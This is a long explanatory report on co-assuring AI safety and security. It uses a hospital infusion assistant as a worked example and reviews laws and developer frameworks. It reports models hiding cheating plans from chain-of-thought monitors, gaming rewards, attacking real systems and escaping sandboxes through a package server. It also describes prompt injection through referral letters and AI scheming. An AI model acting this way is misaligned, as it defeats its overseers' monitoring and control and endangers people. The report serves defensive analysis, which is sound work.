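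Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 tasks and writes down its plan in its chain of thought in 90 of those cases. If a grader penalises such plans, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. After training, it might cheat in 60 tasks and write down its plan in only six. A developer who relied on the chains of thought would measure a 93 per cent fall in cheating, but the actual fall would be 40 per cent. The number of hidden cases would rise from ten to 54.

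Keeping training and monitoring separate is hard. Anthropic tries not to train on chains of thought, for the same reason as OpenAI, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs because of several software misconfigurations. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the software and added technical barriers against such accidents. When it later introduced a monitor to detect escape attempts during training, it adapted the monitor to give models less incentive to evade it.

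A developer who finds evidence of cheating in a model's chain of thought can still act on it by looking for the training task that rewarded the cheating. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, which was one of several signs that the model was gaming its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing. Changing the tasks corrects the cause without penalising the model for what it writes. But a developer who kept changing them until the monitor found nothing might still end up with a model that hides its plans well.

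A chain of thought can mislead people even when no grader has seen it. In July Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the internet was simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. Its researchers resumed the Mythos 5 run from earlier points after making it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the breaches partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task. The reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors into accepting that the environment was simulated. A monitor that also follows network traffic has evidence independent of the model's account.

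Training can spoil tests in the same way. After the breaches, Anthropic added a hacking task that can't be solved within the rules to its pre-release tests. If it also trained models on that task, a pass might show only that they had learned this case. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training. Anthropic used such a test to measure biased reasoning and found less of it when it added more training tasks designed to improve alignment. This is better evidence of general improvement than a high score on the training tasks would be.

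Better software can prevent developers from accidentally training on chains of thought, but it can't remove the conflict between using them for training and using them for monitoring. If a dangerous habit appears shortly before release, the quickest way to reduce it may be to penalise the model whenever it writes about the habit, including in its chain of thought. The developer then has to decide whether reducing the habit quickly is worth making what remains of it harder to detect.

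### Security patches and safety certificates

A safety certificate applies to the version of the system that somebody examined. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has a certificate, and a researcher discovers that attackers can take control of it by hiding instructions in documents that patients upload. The developer writes a patch. If the hospital installs it at once, the chatbot may answer differently from the version that produced the 30,000 answers its pharmacists checked. If the hospital waits for a new certificate, the chatbot remains open to a known attack in the meantime.

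Johnson and colleagues found that safety and security arguments go out of date at different rates, which is the source of the conflict. A security patch that changes only a few lines of code may affect safety too little to invalidate the safety case, but somebody has to establish that it does.

Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each day that an attacker exploits the hole. If the hospital waits 60 days for a new certificate before installing the patch, the chance of an attack in that time is 1 − 0.995^60, or about 26 per cent. If it spends five days checking only the answers that the patch could affect, the chance is about 2.5 per cent. The hospital has to compare the harms as well as the probabilities. If the unchecked patch had a 1 per cent chance of causing a dangerous fault, a 60-day wait would look unreasonable on the probabilities alone, but the attacker might only read appointment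 times, while the fault might lead to a fatal dose.

Engineers can make this choice easier by keeping the patch away from the parts that the safety case depends on. If the developer blocks the hidden instructions with a separate program that checks uploaded documents, the hospital mainly has to test that program and its connection to the chatbot. If the developer retrains the model instead, any answer might change, as happened when researchers trained models on insecure code, and the pharmacists would have to repeat much of their work. But a separate program may be easier for attackers to get around, so the hospital might use it only until somebody has tested a retrained model.

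The hospital could also turn off document uploads until it has checked the patch. Patients would lose a convenient feature for a few days, but the hospital would neither leave the hole open nor rely on an unchecked version. Turning off the vulnerable part is harder when it is essential, such as the software that controls a car's brakes. The manufacturer has to decide, preferably before anyone finds a hole, how serious one must be to justify installing a patch without a new certificate.

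## How can a design team keep the three properties aligned?

A car maker can decide in advance when to install an uncertified patch only if its safety and security engineers have talked to each other. Keeping safety and security work consistent is called co-assurance. Some engineers do this by merging the two analyses into one method. Others keep the analyses separate but plan points at which each team gets the information it needs from the other.

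To compare the two strategies, suppose the hospital wants an AI assistant that proposes rates for infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein. The assistant, a language model, reads the patient's notes and suggests a rate. A nurse checks the suggestion and confirms it on the pump. All the figures for this hospital are invented. A real team would list dozens of hazards and threats, but this one starts with two of each:

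- Dangerous rate (hazard): the pump is running at a rate that could harm the patient.
- Blocked change (hazard): the pump will not accept a new rate that the patient urgently needs.
- Planted instruction (threat): an outsider hides text in a referral letter that tells the assistant to propose a higher rate.
- Unattended pump (threat): a visitor changes the rate at the bedside.

Either threat can lead to a dangerous rate. A login screen on the pump would stop the visitor, but it could also block a needed change.

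### Merging the analyses

STPA-Sec extends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which analysts treat accidents as failures of control. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and ask how each control action could become dangerous. At the hospital, one control action is setting the rate, which is dangerous if the rate is too high or if the nurse changes it too late. In STPA-Sec, analysts look for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, so a tired nurse and a planted instruction appear in the same analysis.

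Analysts can do this before anyone has written the software, and many safety engineers already know STPA. But *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) cites a car industry case study that found significant limitations in STPA-Sec. It was most useful while engineers were still working out the concept, and it did not meet all the needs of co-assurance on its own. The hospital's analysts might conclude that a forged rate is dangerous without learning which flaw in the pump's software would let someone forge one.

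FMVEA (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) starts from the components instead. It extends an older safety method, FMEA, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail. As Nigam and colleagues explain, they usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. In FMVEA, the analysts also list the vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit in each component, and the effects.

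Each row of the FMVEA table lists a single cause, so analysts can miss an attack that needs several steps. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction to triple the rate and separately raise the limit at which the pump sounds an alarm. The frequency scores also help little against attacks, just as reliability figures helped little for the controllers that Triton reached.

Johnson and Kelly find similar trade-offs in other merged methods. One, SAHARA, brings both kinds of engineers together for structured brainstorming, but the sessions take a lot of time and depend on every participant being competent. Diagrams that combine faults with attacks are precise, but they represent dependent events badly, so analysts may misidentify an attacker's route.

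Some of the difficulties come from how companies organise their staff. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members can't attend every joint meeting. A safety engineer who judges a security question alone may be overconfident because he or she doesn't know enough about security. Several major security patches may also come out before a team can repeat a merged analysis. Nigam and colleagues also doubt that a single model can serve both fields, since security engineers rarely work with safety techniques and safety engineers are not trained to analyse attacks in depth.

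All these critics were proposing their own alternatives. A small team designing one simple product might still do well with a merged workshop, which at least guarantees that the two sides meet.

### Linking separate analyses

Johnson and Kelly propose what they call independent co-assurance, in which each team keeps its own methods and experts. Their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) has two parts, one for technical risks and one for the people and organisation behind the analysis. Johnson and colleagues divide the technical work into five steps, which the hospital could follow like this:

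1. The teams agree on a shared vocabulary. The safety engineers may call a pump "unavailable" when it has broken down, and the security engineers when an attacker has blocked it. They agree to use the word for both and to record the cause separately.
2. The safety engineers analyse the system with their usual methods and find the dangerous rate and the blocked change.
3. The security engineers do the same with theirs and find the planted instruction and the unattended pump.
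4. The teams draw causal links between their findings. They record that a planted instruction can contribute to a dangerous rate, and that a login requirement can cause a blocked change.
5. When something changes, they follow the links to see what else it affects. If the security engineers plan to replace a four-digit code with a long password, the link shows them that they need to tell the safety engineers first.

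A causal link can run in either direction, since a vulnerability may contribute to a hazard and the harm a hazard could do may motivate an attack. Johnson and colleagues list only ad hoc methods for handling security controls that conflict with safety requirements, which is the case the hospital faces.

The teams exchange the information for these links at synchronisation points, planned moments when each must give the other something specific. Standards for aircraft and medical devices already require some of these points, but Johnson and colleagues consider them the bare minimum. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) describes a synchronisation point in the car industry's security standard. Security engineers who analyse attacks on a headlamp must rate the damage if it goes out at night, and they have to take the safety part of that rating from the industry's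 safety standard instead of inventing their own.

The hospital might plan four synchronisation points:

| When | What the safety engineers provide | What the security engineers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Before design starts | The hazards, and how quickly each could harm a patient | The threat model |
| When a first design exists | The functions that must work in an emergency | The controls that might block or delay those functions |
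| Before the first trial on a ward | The safety claims that depend on security | The evidence for those claims, and the attacks it does not cover |
| Every month in use | Pump events that nobody can explain | New vulnerabilities and planned patches |

Safety engineers value transparency, but a detailed safety argument can also reveal a system's weaknesses to an attacker. That is partly why the teams specify what they exchange, and it is why SSAF includes steps for restricting what they share.

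The other part of the framework, the socio-technical model, covers the reasons to trust the links. The engineers examine five kinds of factors: people, processes, organisational structure, tools and the concepts each side uses. Some factors, such as the analysts' competence, directly affect confidence in the technical argument. Others affect it indirectly, such as whether teams have a deadline for answering each other's questions and whether someone has the authority to settle conflicts. If nobody at the hospital can decide between quick access and a strict login, the teams may record the conflict accurately but leave it unresolved. Johnson and colleagues expect organisations to create a new role for this, similar to a systems integrator, who makes separately built parts work together.

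### The case study of 48 requirements

Johnson and colleagues tried out the technical part on 27 software design requirements from the safety standard IEC 61508 and 21 from the Common Criteria, a security standard. They first sorted each standard's requirements separately, then refined the categories together until they had seven types, and linked requirements of the same type. The group for resource use and timing, for example, contained six safety requirements, including a guaranteed maximum response time, and four security requirements, including reliable time stamps.

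They then defined four system states. In one, the system met all its safety requirements. In each of the others, it violated one group of requirements: those for resource use and timing, behaviour during failures, or communication.

Finally, they put the links into a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which the probability of each condition depends on the conditions linked to it. Suppose the hospital's pumps have a 5 per cent chance of responding too late if their clocks are sound and a 60 per cent chance if somebody has tampered with the clocks. With a 10 per cent chance of tampering, the overall chance of a late response is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5 per cent. If a security engineer records that tampering has occurred, the figure rises to 60 per cent. A safety engineer can then act on the warning without understanding the security requirement behind it.

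The case study showed that engineers can carry out the five steps on two real standards and produce links that other projects might reuse. Johnson and colleagues grouped the requirements by expert judgement, but they documented their reasoning using grounded theory, a social science method, so that others could dispute or repeat it.

The study did not involve a real product or two working teams, so the socio-technical part was hard to evaluate. The four states are a simplification that assumes engineers can always repair a violation in time, which Johnson and colleagues concede is unlikely. The network does not model time, although the different speeds of safety and security work are one of the main problems the framework is meant to solve. It also covered only the effects of security failures on safety, not the reverse. The case for linking the analyses instead of merging them therefore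 depends more on a plausible account of how engineers work than on measured results.

### Threats as defeaters of a safety claim

The hospital could use an approach called security-informed safety to start linking the analyses. The engineers take a safety claim and ask how an attacker could make it false. Each threat they find is a defeater of the claim, and they have to treat it like any other defeater in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby point to guidance on this approach from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

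Nigam and colleagues show how a security assessment might change confidence in a safety case. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Suppose the safety engineers have considered only accidental faults and arrive at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the claim that no pump runs at a dangerous rate. The team also chooses a weight w, which is larger the more the claim depends on security. Depending on the result of the security assessment, the team divides two of the values by 1 + w and adds what they lose to the third. With w = 2, the results, rounded to two decimal places, are:

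| Security assessment | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has done one | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| The risk of attack is acceptable | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The risk of attack is unacceptable | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

In the first row, which is the most useful, belief in the claim falls from 0.70 to 0.23 because nobody has looked for attacks, although nobody has found one. The exact figures deserve less trust, because the team chooses the weight by judgement and could ignore security altogether by setting it to zero. An average can also hide one fatal problem among many solved ones. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this by requiring engineers to deal with every defeater individually. The numbers are therefore better for deciding what to examine next than for deciding whether to use the pump.

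Security-informed safety also means asking how attackers could exploit the safety mechanisms. Nigam and colleagues give the example of an airbag that inflates only when two sensors indicate a crash. Safety engineers add this check to stop the airbag from inflating in a parked car. But an attacker who disables the check can stop the airbag from inflating in a real crash, so the security engineers have to list the check under both hazards, unwanted inflation and failure to inflate. If they add a further test to block forged commands, the safety engineers must make sure that it doesn't block genuine ones. The teams take turns like this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

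### A guard outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby advise engineers to treat an AI model as an untrusted black box and to check its output from outside with a program called a guard. A guard works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the assistant has to weigh the patient's pain, kidney function and other drugs to find the right infusion rate, but a short program can check that the rate is within a pharmacist's limits just by comparing numbers.

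The limits define what Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain, a region of operation in which the system stays safe. Engineers can often describe such a region without understanding everything inside the system. Nuclear operators, for instance, monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows instead of modelling the whole reactor core.

The hospital's guard accepts a rate r only if L ≤ r ≤ U, where the limits L and U depend on the drug and the patient's weight. If the limits for a painkiller are 0 and 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, a patient who weighs 60 kilograms can receive at most 30 millilitres per hour. If an instruction planted in the letter makes the assistant propose 300 millilitres per hour, the guard rejects that rate, however persuasive the letter was. The guard has to get the patient's weight from the nurse, because an attacker who controls the assistant could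 otherwise make the patient seem heavier.

But if the patient needs 10 millilitres per hour and the assistant proposes 28, the guard accepts it. The guard limits how much harm the assistant can do but doesn't ensure that the rate is right, so the hospital needs further layers of protection. The nurse compares the proposal with the patient's condition, and a separate monitor sounds an alarm if the patient's breathing slows. Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to plan for recovery as well as prevention, so doctors need to have an antidote ready.

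The layers should not all depend on the assistant. If the nurse sees only the assistant's explanation, one planted instruction could mislead both the model and the nurse. The pump's screen should show the patient's measurements and the guard's limits next to the proposal. The guard also needs its own hardware, a program that the assistant can't alter, and a table of limits that only pharmacists can change. Otherwise an attacker could rewrite the guard, as the Triton attackers did with the plant's emergency controllers.

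Bloomfield and Rushby are scornful of developers who rely on adjusting the model itself, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". Their later paper calls the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem. The hospital doesn't have to agree. A better-trained assistant will propose fewer harmful rates within the limits, where the guard can't help. The hospital only has to avoid depending on that training for safety.

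### Emergency access against a strict login

A guard can only enforce the requirements that engineers give it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident was caused by a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Investigators have instead traced accidents to requirements that missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. The hospital should therefore look for conflicts between requirements before it builds anything.

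Nigam and colleagues show how a program can find conflicts between safety and security requirements, using the example of an emergency door. The safety engineers require the door to unlock when the fire alarm goes off. The security engineers require it to stay locked unless someone has shown a valid pass. The program searches for requirements that mention the same signal, in this case the lock, and checks whether they can ever conflict. In a fire, if nobody has shown a pass, the door must be both locked and unlocked. The engineers can resolve the contradiction by requiring the door to stay locked only when there is no fire and nobody has shown a valid pass.

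The hospital's requirements have the same form:

- Safety: Emergency ⇒ Accept (in an emergency, the pump accepts a new rate).
- Security: not Login ⇒ not Accept (unless someone has logged in, it does not).

They contradict each other when there is an emergency and nobody has logged in. But the hospital can't simply copy the solution for the door. A fire detector decides whether there is a fire, whereas at the bedside a person declares an emergency by pressing a button, and the visitor can press it too. The program can find the contradiction, but people have to choose the design. The team considers three:

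| Design | A nurse who has not logged in during an emergency | A visitor at an unattended pump |
|---|---|---|
| Login always required | Has to log in before changing the rate | Cannot change the rate |
| Open override | Can set any rate that the guard allows | Can set any rate that the guard allows |
| Limited override | Can set any rate within a narrower emergency range | Can do the same, but sets off an alarm |

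The team chooses the limited override. Doctors and pharmacists set the emergency range for each drug. For a painkiller, the range starts at zero, so anyone can stop the infusion. For a drug that maintains blood pressure, stopping could be fatal, so the range starts above zero. The pump keeps the new rate until a nurse logs in to confirm or change it, because switching back automatically could undo an urgent treatment. The alarm sounds until then, and pressing the button again does not widen the range.

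Suppose there are 50 emergencies a year in which the person at the bedside has not logged in, and logging in would cause a dangerous delay in 4 per cent of them. If the pump always required a login, the hospital should expect two dangerous delays a year. If the emergency range covers 45 of the 50, only five still require a login, and the hospital should expect one dangerous delay every five years on average.

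There is no comparable figure for how often a visitor will tamper with a pump, so the team limits the worst that a visitor can do. It sets each range so that patients can tolerate either end for five minutes, and requires nurses to respond to the alarm within that time. The hospital can test both the patients' tolerance and the nurses' response time. The medical director accepts in writing the remaining risk of delay, so that it is clear who made the decision.

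### A short assurance case

Before writing the assurance case, the team has to say which attackers it covers. Safety engineers have established ways to check that they haven't overlooked a hazard, but security engineers have no precise definition of a complete assessment, as Nigam and colleagues point out. They suggest several, such as covering all known attacks or everything that an attacker with specified abilities could do. The hospital chooses the second and specifies attackers who can send documents and touch the pump but can't open it or obtain a pharmacist's password.

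A first version of the case might look like this:

- Claim: on adult wards whose nurses have trained with the assistant, fewer than one infusion in 2,000 runs at a dangerous rate.
- Argument: the guard blocks every rate outside the approved limits, and the nurses catch nearly all dangerous rates within them.
- Evidence: engineers have proved that the guard's program rejects every rate outside its table. In a supervised trial of 6,000 infusions, pharmacists found no dangerous rate after the nurse's check.
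- Security defeater: an attacker who plants an instruction in a letter can make the assistant propose the most harmful rate that the guard allows, with a convincing reason for it.

The trial supports the claim for ordinary use with 95 per cent confidence, because the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/6,000, or one in 2,000. But nobody planted instructions during the trial. If attackers did so for 1 per cent of patients, and nurses missed half of the resulting infusion rates, one infusion in 200 would be dangerous, which is ten times the claimed limit.

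A determined attacker would probably find a wording that works even if the assistant were trained to ignore such instructions, so the security engineers put a conventional program between the letters and the assistant. The program passes on only drug names, doses and test results, in a fixed format. The safety engineers point out that letters often mention allergies in ordinary sentences, which the assistant would no longer see. The teams agree to add a list of allergies to the format and to require nurses to read the letter themselves before the first infusion.

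An attacker can still write a false test result in a letter, so the pump's screen shows where each value came from. A dishonest employee could plant an instruction in the hospital's own notes. The team can't rule this out, so it records this as a remaining risk and logs who wrote each note. The team also has to repeat the trial, because the first 6,000 infusions were done with an earlier version of the assistant, which read whole letters.

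The people writing the case may start from the conclusion that the system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert views, raises the same risk for AI safety cases. The hospital could reduce this risk by paying an outside team to look for defeaters and letting that team add them to the case without the writers' permission.

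### Events that reopen the case

The case applies to a particular assistant on particular wards, and both will change. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI governance* points out that an AI agent consists of a model together with its prompts, memory, data, tools and permissions, and that changing any of them can change the risk even if the model stays the same. The hospital therefore lists in advance the events that reopen the case:

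| Event | What the team has to check again |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or replaces the model | The trial, because the nurses may face different mistakes |
| The assistant gets access to a new kind of document or a new tool | The defence against planted instructions |
| The hospital adds a drug, or a ward starts treating children | The guard's limits and the emergency ranges |
| Someone discovers a vulnerability in the pump or the guard | The claim that the guard still runs the approved program |
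| Nurses take longer than five minutes to respond to an alarm | The emergency ranges and the number of false alarms |
| A pump rejects a rate or stops for no known reason | Both analyses, because the cause could be a fault or an attack |

The last event is there because engineers at the plant that Triton attacked treated the first shutdown as an equipment fault.

The hospital would be tempted to ignore the list if every event on it meant redoing the whole case. Dantas and colleagues recommend changing only the parts of a case that an update affects. They cite an aviation industry claim that changing a single line of code can cost millions of dollars in new certification work. The causal links make partial revision possible. Retraining the model affects much more of the case than adding a new drug, which affects the limits but not the program that compares them with the proposed rate. The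 proof about that program therefore still holds when a drug is added.

The team also has to decide what happens on the ward while a case is open. If nurses can set the pump without the assistant, as they did before the hospital bought it, the hospital can switch the assistant off until the team has finished. But the hospital has to keep nurses in practice at setting the pump themselves, or switching off the assistant will become a hazard too.

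### Can engineers bound what a highly capable AI will do?

The hospital's methods work because the team can list what the assistant reads and what it can change. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Long (2026) doubts that engineers can apply such methods to highly capable AI. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, where Johnson and Kelly developed their framework. He argues that anyone who tries will immediately run into hard scientific problems from agent foundations, which studies what agents are and how they pursue goals.

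Long explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If it is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the engineers become responsible for things they can't control. They then argue that the system is safe under specified conditions, and usually only for its intended use.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how an agent can violate these assumptions. OpenAI's engineers treated the package server as a place to download software, but the agents used it to exchange messages and get out of their sandboxes. A boundary drawn around the agents and their sandboxes would have left out the server, while covering everything the agents eventually reached would have meant including another company's computers.

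Guards may not solve this problem either. A column republished by the blog Crooked Timber, *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’ results in a website breach* (2026), argues that constraining agents with guardrails is naive because the whole point of giving a program a task is for it to get around obstacles. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* similarly suggests that nobody may be able to give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification, or to give them in time.

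The required confidence is also very high if the possible harm is catastrophic. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* considers scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. It roughly estimates a 15 per cent chance that future evidence will be good enough to lower the probability of scheming to 3 per cent. To lower it to 0.25 per cent, developers would then need further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. (A probability of 3 per cent means odds of about 1 to 32. Dividing by 13 gives about 1 to 420, or 0.24 per cent.) Even the good red team described earlier would not provide that much, because its failure to break a model raised the odds in the model's favour only ninefold. These figures are one person's guesses, but they indicate that a few reassuring tests would be far from enough.

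One response is to make the assurance case for the application instead of the model. The infusion assistant can only send a number to the guard and a message to the nurse, so the guard's limits hold however capable the model is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach, but they admit it gets harder as the AI does more of the work. For an agent that writes software or answers letters, engineers can't easily specify what a correct result is, let alone check it with a short program. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the defences against a superintelligent system to lie outside the system, and they considered such systems remote when they published, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

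Another reply is to limit what the AI can do. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes systems that are capable enough for their task but too weak in other respects to do unlimited harm or prevent people from stopping them, even if they are scheming. The Crooked Timber column is contemptuous of guardrails but ends up with a similar remedy, predicting that agents will mostly have to give up abilities such as logging in to websites and making payments. Taking away a password is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. But general-purpose models acquire many abilities together, so developers may find it hard to show that a dangerous one is missing. Customers also want agents that can log in and pay.

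Some researchers are instead trying to write a case about the model itself. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system trained through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge answers they could not assess alone. The case makes four main claims: the system has become good at debating, a good debater is mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The sketch lists problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was compelling. The last claim still depends on where the system is used. An occasional lie about an infusion rate might be tolerable on a ward with a guard, but a single lie from an agent that controls a company's network might be enough to cause serious harm.

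A team that can't complete an assurance case has also learned that it can't yet justify deploying the system as designed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If nobody can draw a boundary around an agent with open internet access, the team has good reason to withhold that access, even before anyone has worked out the missing theory. This approach works only if somebody can refuse to deploy the agent, and it doesn't protect against a developer who deploys without a case.

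Long's objection is therefore much stronger for an agent that can run programs and open accounts than for the infusion assistant. But the assistant can still affect the world through the nurse who reads its explanations. A persuasive model with harmful goals could convince nurses to accept bad rates within the guard's limits. The hospital could restrict the assistant to showing a number and the measurements it used. Nurses would then lose the explanations that help them notice unintended mistakes, so the safety and security engineers would have another conflict to settle.

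## What do laws, standards and developers' frameworks require?

The hospital's engineers looked for conflicts between safety and security because they thought it wise. Most laws, standards and company policies for AI require some safety and some security, and a growing number require an independent check. Very few require anyone to check whether safety and security measures interfere with each other, and those that do leave the answer to the developer.

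### NIST's voluntary framework

Under NIST's risk framework, a safe AI system does not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure one maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. Qi and colleagues point out that NIST also recommends that safety engineers learn from fields such as transport and healthcare, and security engineers from its own Cybersecurity Framework. These methods suit each team, but a hospital that followed both recommendations would still have to plan its own synchronisation points between the two teams.

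NIST goes further than most lawmakers in addressing conflicts. It says that trustworthy AI "requires balancing each of these characteristics", and that organisations should resolve trade-offs openly and be able to justify the result. However, its framework's examples of trade-offs concern privacy, accuracy and interpretability, and none is between safety and security. A company may use its own experts instead of outside assessors, as long as they did not build the system.

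In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They apply when an agent in training or evaluation acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. One practice is to confirm containment before the agents resume work. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July without good grounds for believing that its agents were contained.

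NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. But responders often don't know at first which kind of incident they have. At the plant that Triton attacked, engineers would have turned to Part B after the first shutdown, even though the cause was a cyberattack. The two parts should therefore begin with the same steps.

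### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act, unlike NIST's framework, is binding. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect them against outsiders who try "to alter their use, outputs or performance", for example by poisoning the training data. Article 9 covers safety in the wider sense. It requires developers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

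Of all the provisions in these laws, Article 9 also comes closest to requiring developers to look for conflicts. When developers choose their measures, they must consider the "possible interaction resulting from the combined application" of the Act's requirements and aim for an appropriate balance. Suppose a company trains an image classifier on attacks and it becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Article 15 requires both accuracy and cybersecurity, so the company could not disclaim responsibility for the loss. But the Act doesn't specify how large a loss is acceptable.

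The Act requires an independent check only for some systems. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, developers assess their own compliance. If the AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, the body that examines the product also examines the AI.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

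The rules for general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are risks of large-scale harm, and must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter has separate commitments for the two properties, and each commitment borrows something useful from the other field:

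- Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. A developer can't rely on a filter that works only for well-meaning users.
- For security, the developer must state which attackers its measures are meant to stop, and must include insiders, whom the designers of the reinforced cockpit door overlooked.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A developer may do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code has no separate step for handling conflicts between the two commitments.

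### Paired standards for cars

Car makers have worked with separate safety and security standards for longer than AI developers have. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronic systems fail. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks and, as Zhao describes it, applies from the vehicle's first concept until it is scrapped. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has malfunctioned, for example when a working camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun.

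The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires a company to maintain "effective communication channels" between its functional safety and cybersecurity teams, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement. The headlamp rating that Dantas and colleagues describe is one example of what the teams exchange. But if a login would delay an emergency function, both teams can follow their standards, exchange all the right information and still disagree.

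ISO 26262 requires assessors to be more independent as the danger of a function increases. For the most dangerous functions, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may still work for the same company. In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a government approval authority must also certify the manufacturer's system for managing cybersecurity, an outside check that the ISO standards alone do not guarantee.

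ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends vehicle safety standards to AI. It calls for an assurance argument about the AI component that covers problems such as gaps in the training data. ISO/SAE 21434 still covers attacks. Suppose a camera misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it. The safety team should have anticipated this if a child put the sticker there for fun, and the security team should have if someone designed it to fool the camera. The same weakness in the model causes the error in both cases, so when one team fixes it, the car maker needs to make sure the other team updates its assurance argument.

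### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework for severe risks, and both frameworks treat misuse and theft as separate problems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a deployment standard that limited the model's use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a security standard that made the model's weights harder to steal. The company rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap with separate goals for security, safeguards and model alignment, and regular reports on the risks of its models. The policy requires outside review of these reports only in some circumstances.

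OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, along with security controls against theft. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. Safeguards during development matter for models that customers never use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A committee of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence, advises the company's leaders and can ask for outside opinions.

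The companies have good reason to separate misuse from theft, because each needs its own evidence. But a thief who has the weights can run the model without its filters and train away its refusals, so a claim that safeguards prevent misuse depends on a claim that nobody can steal the model. Neither framework has a general procedure for cases where preventing misuse conflicts with preventing theft. For example, a developer may want to store users' conversations for longer to detect misuse, but the stored conversations would be valuable to an intruder.

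A developer can also change its framework. Semafor reported that the new version of Anthropic's framework dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Such changes may be improvements, but a customer who relied on the old wording has no say in them.

### Annual audits in Illinois

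Illinois will make it harder for developers to depart quietly from their frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, after the state House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

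The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Act therefore requires safety only against disasters, and a chatbot that killed one patient with a wrong dose would fall outside its definition.

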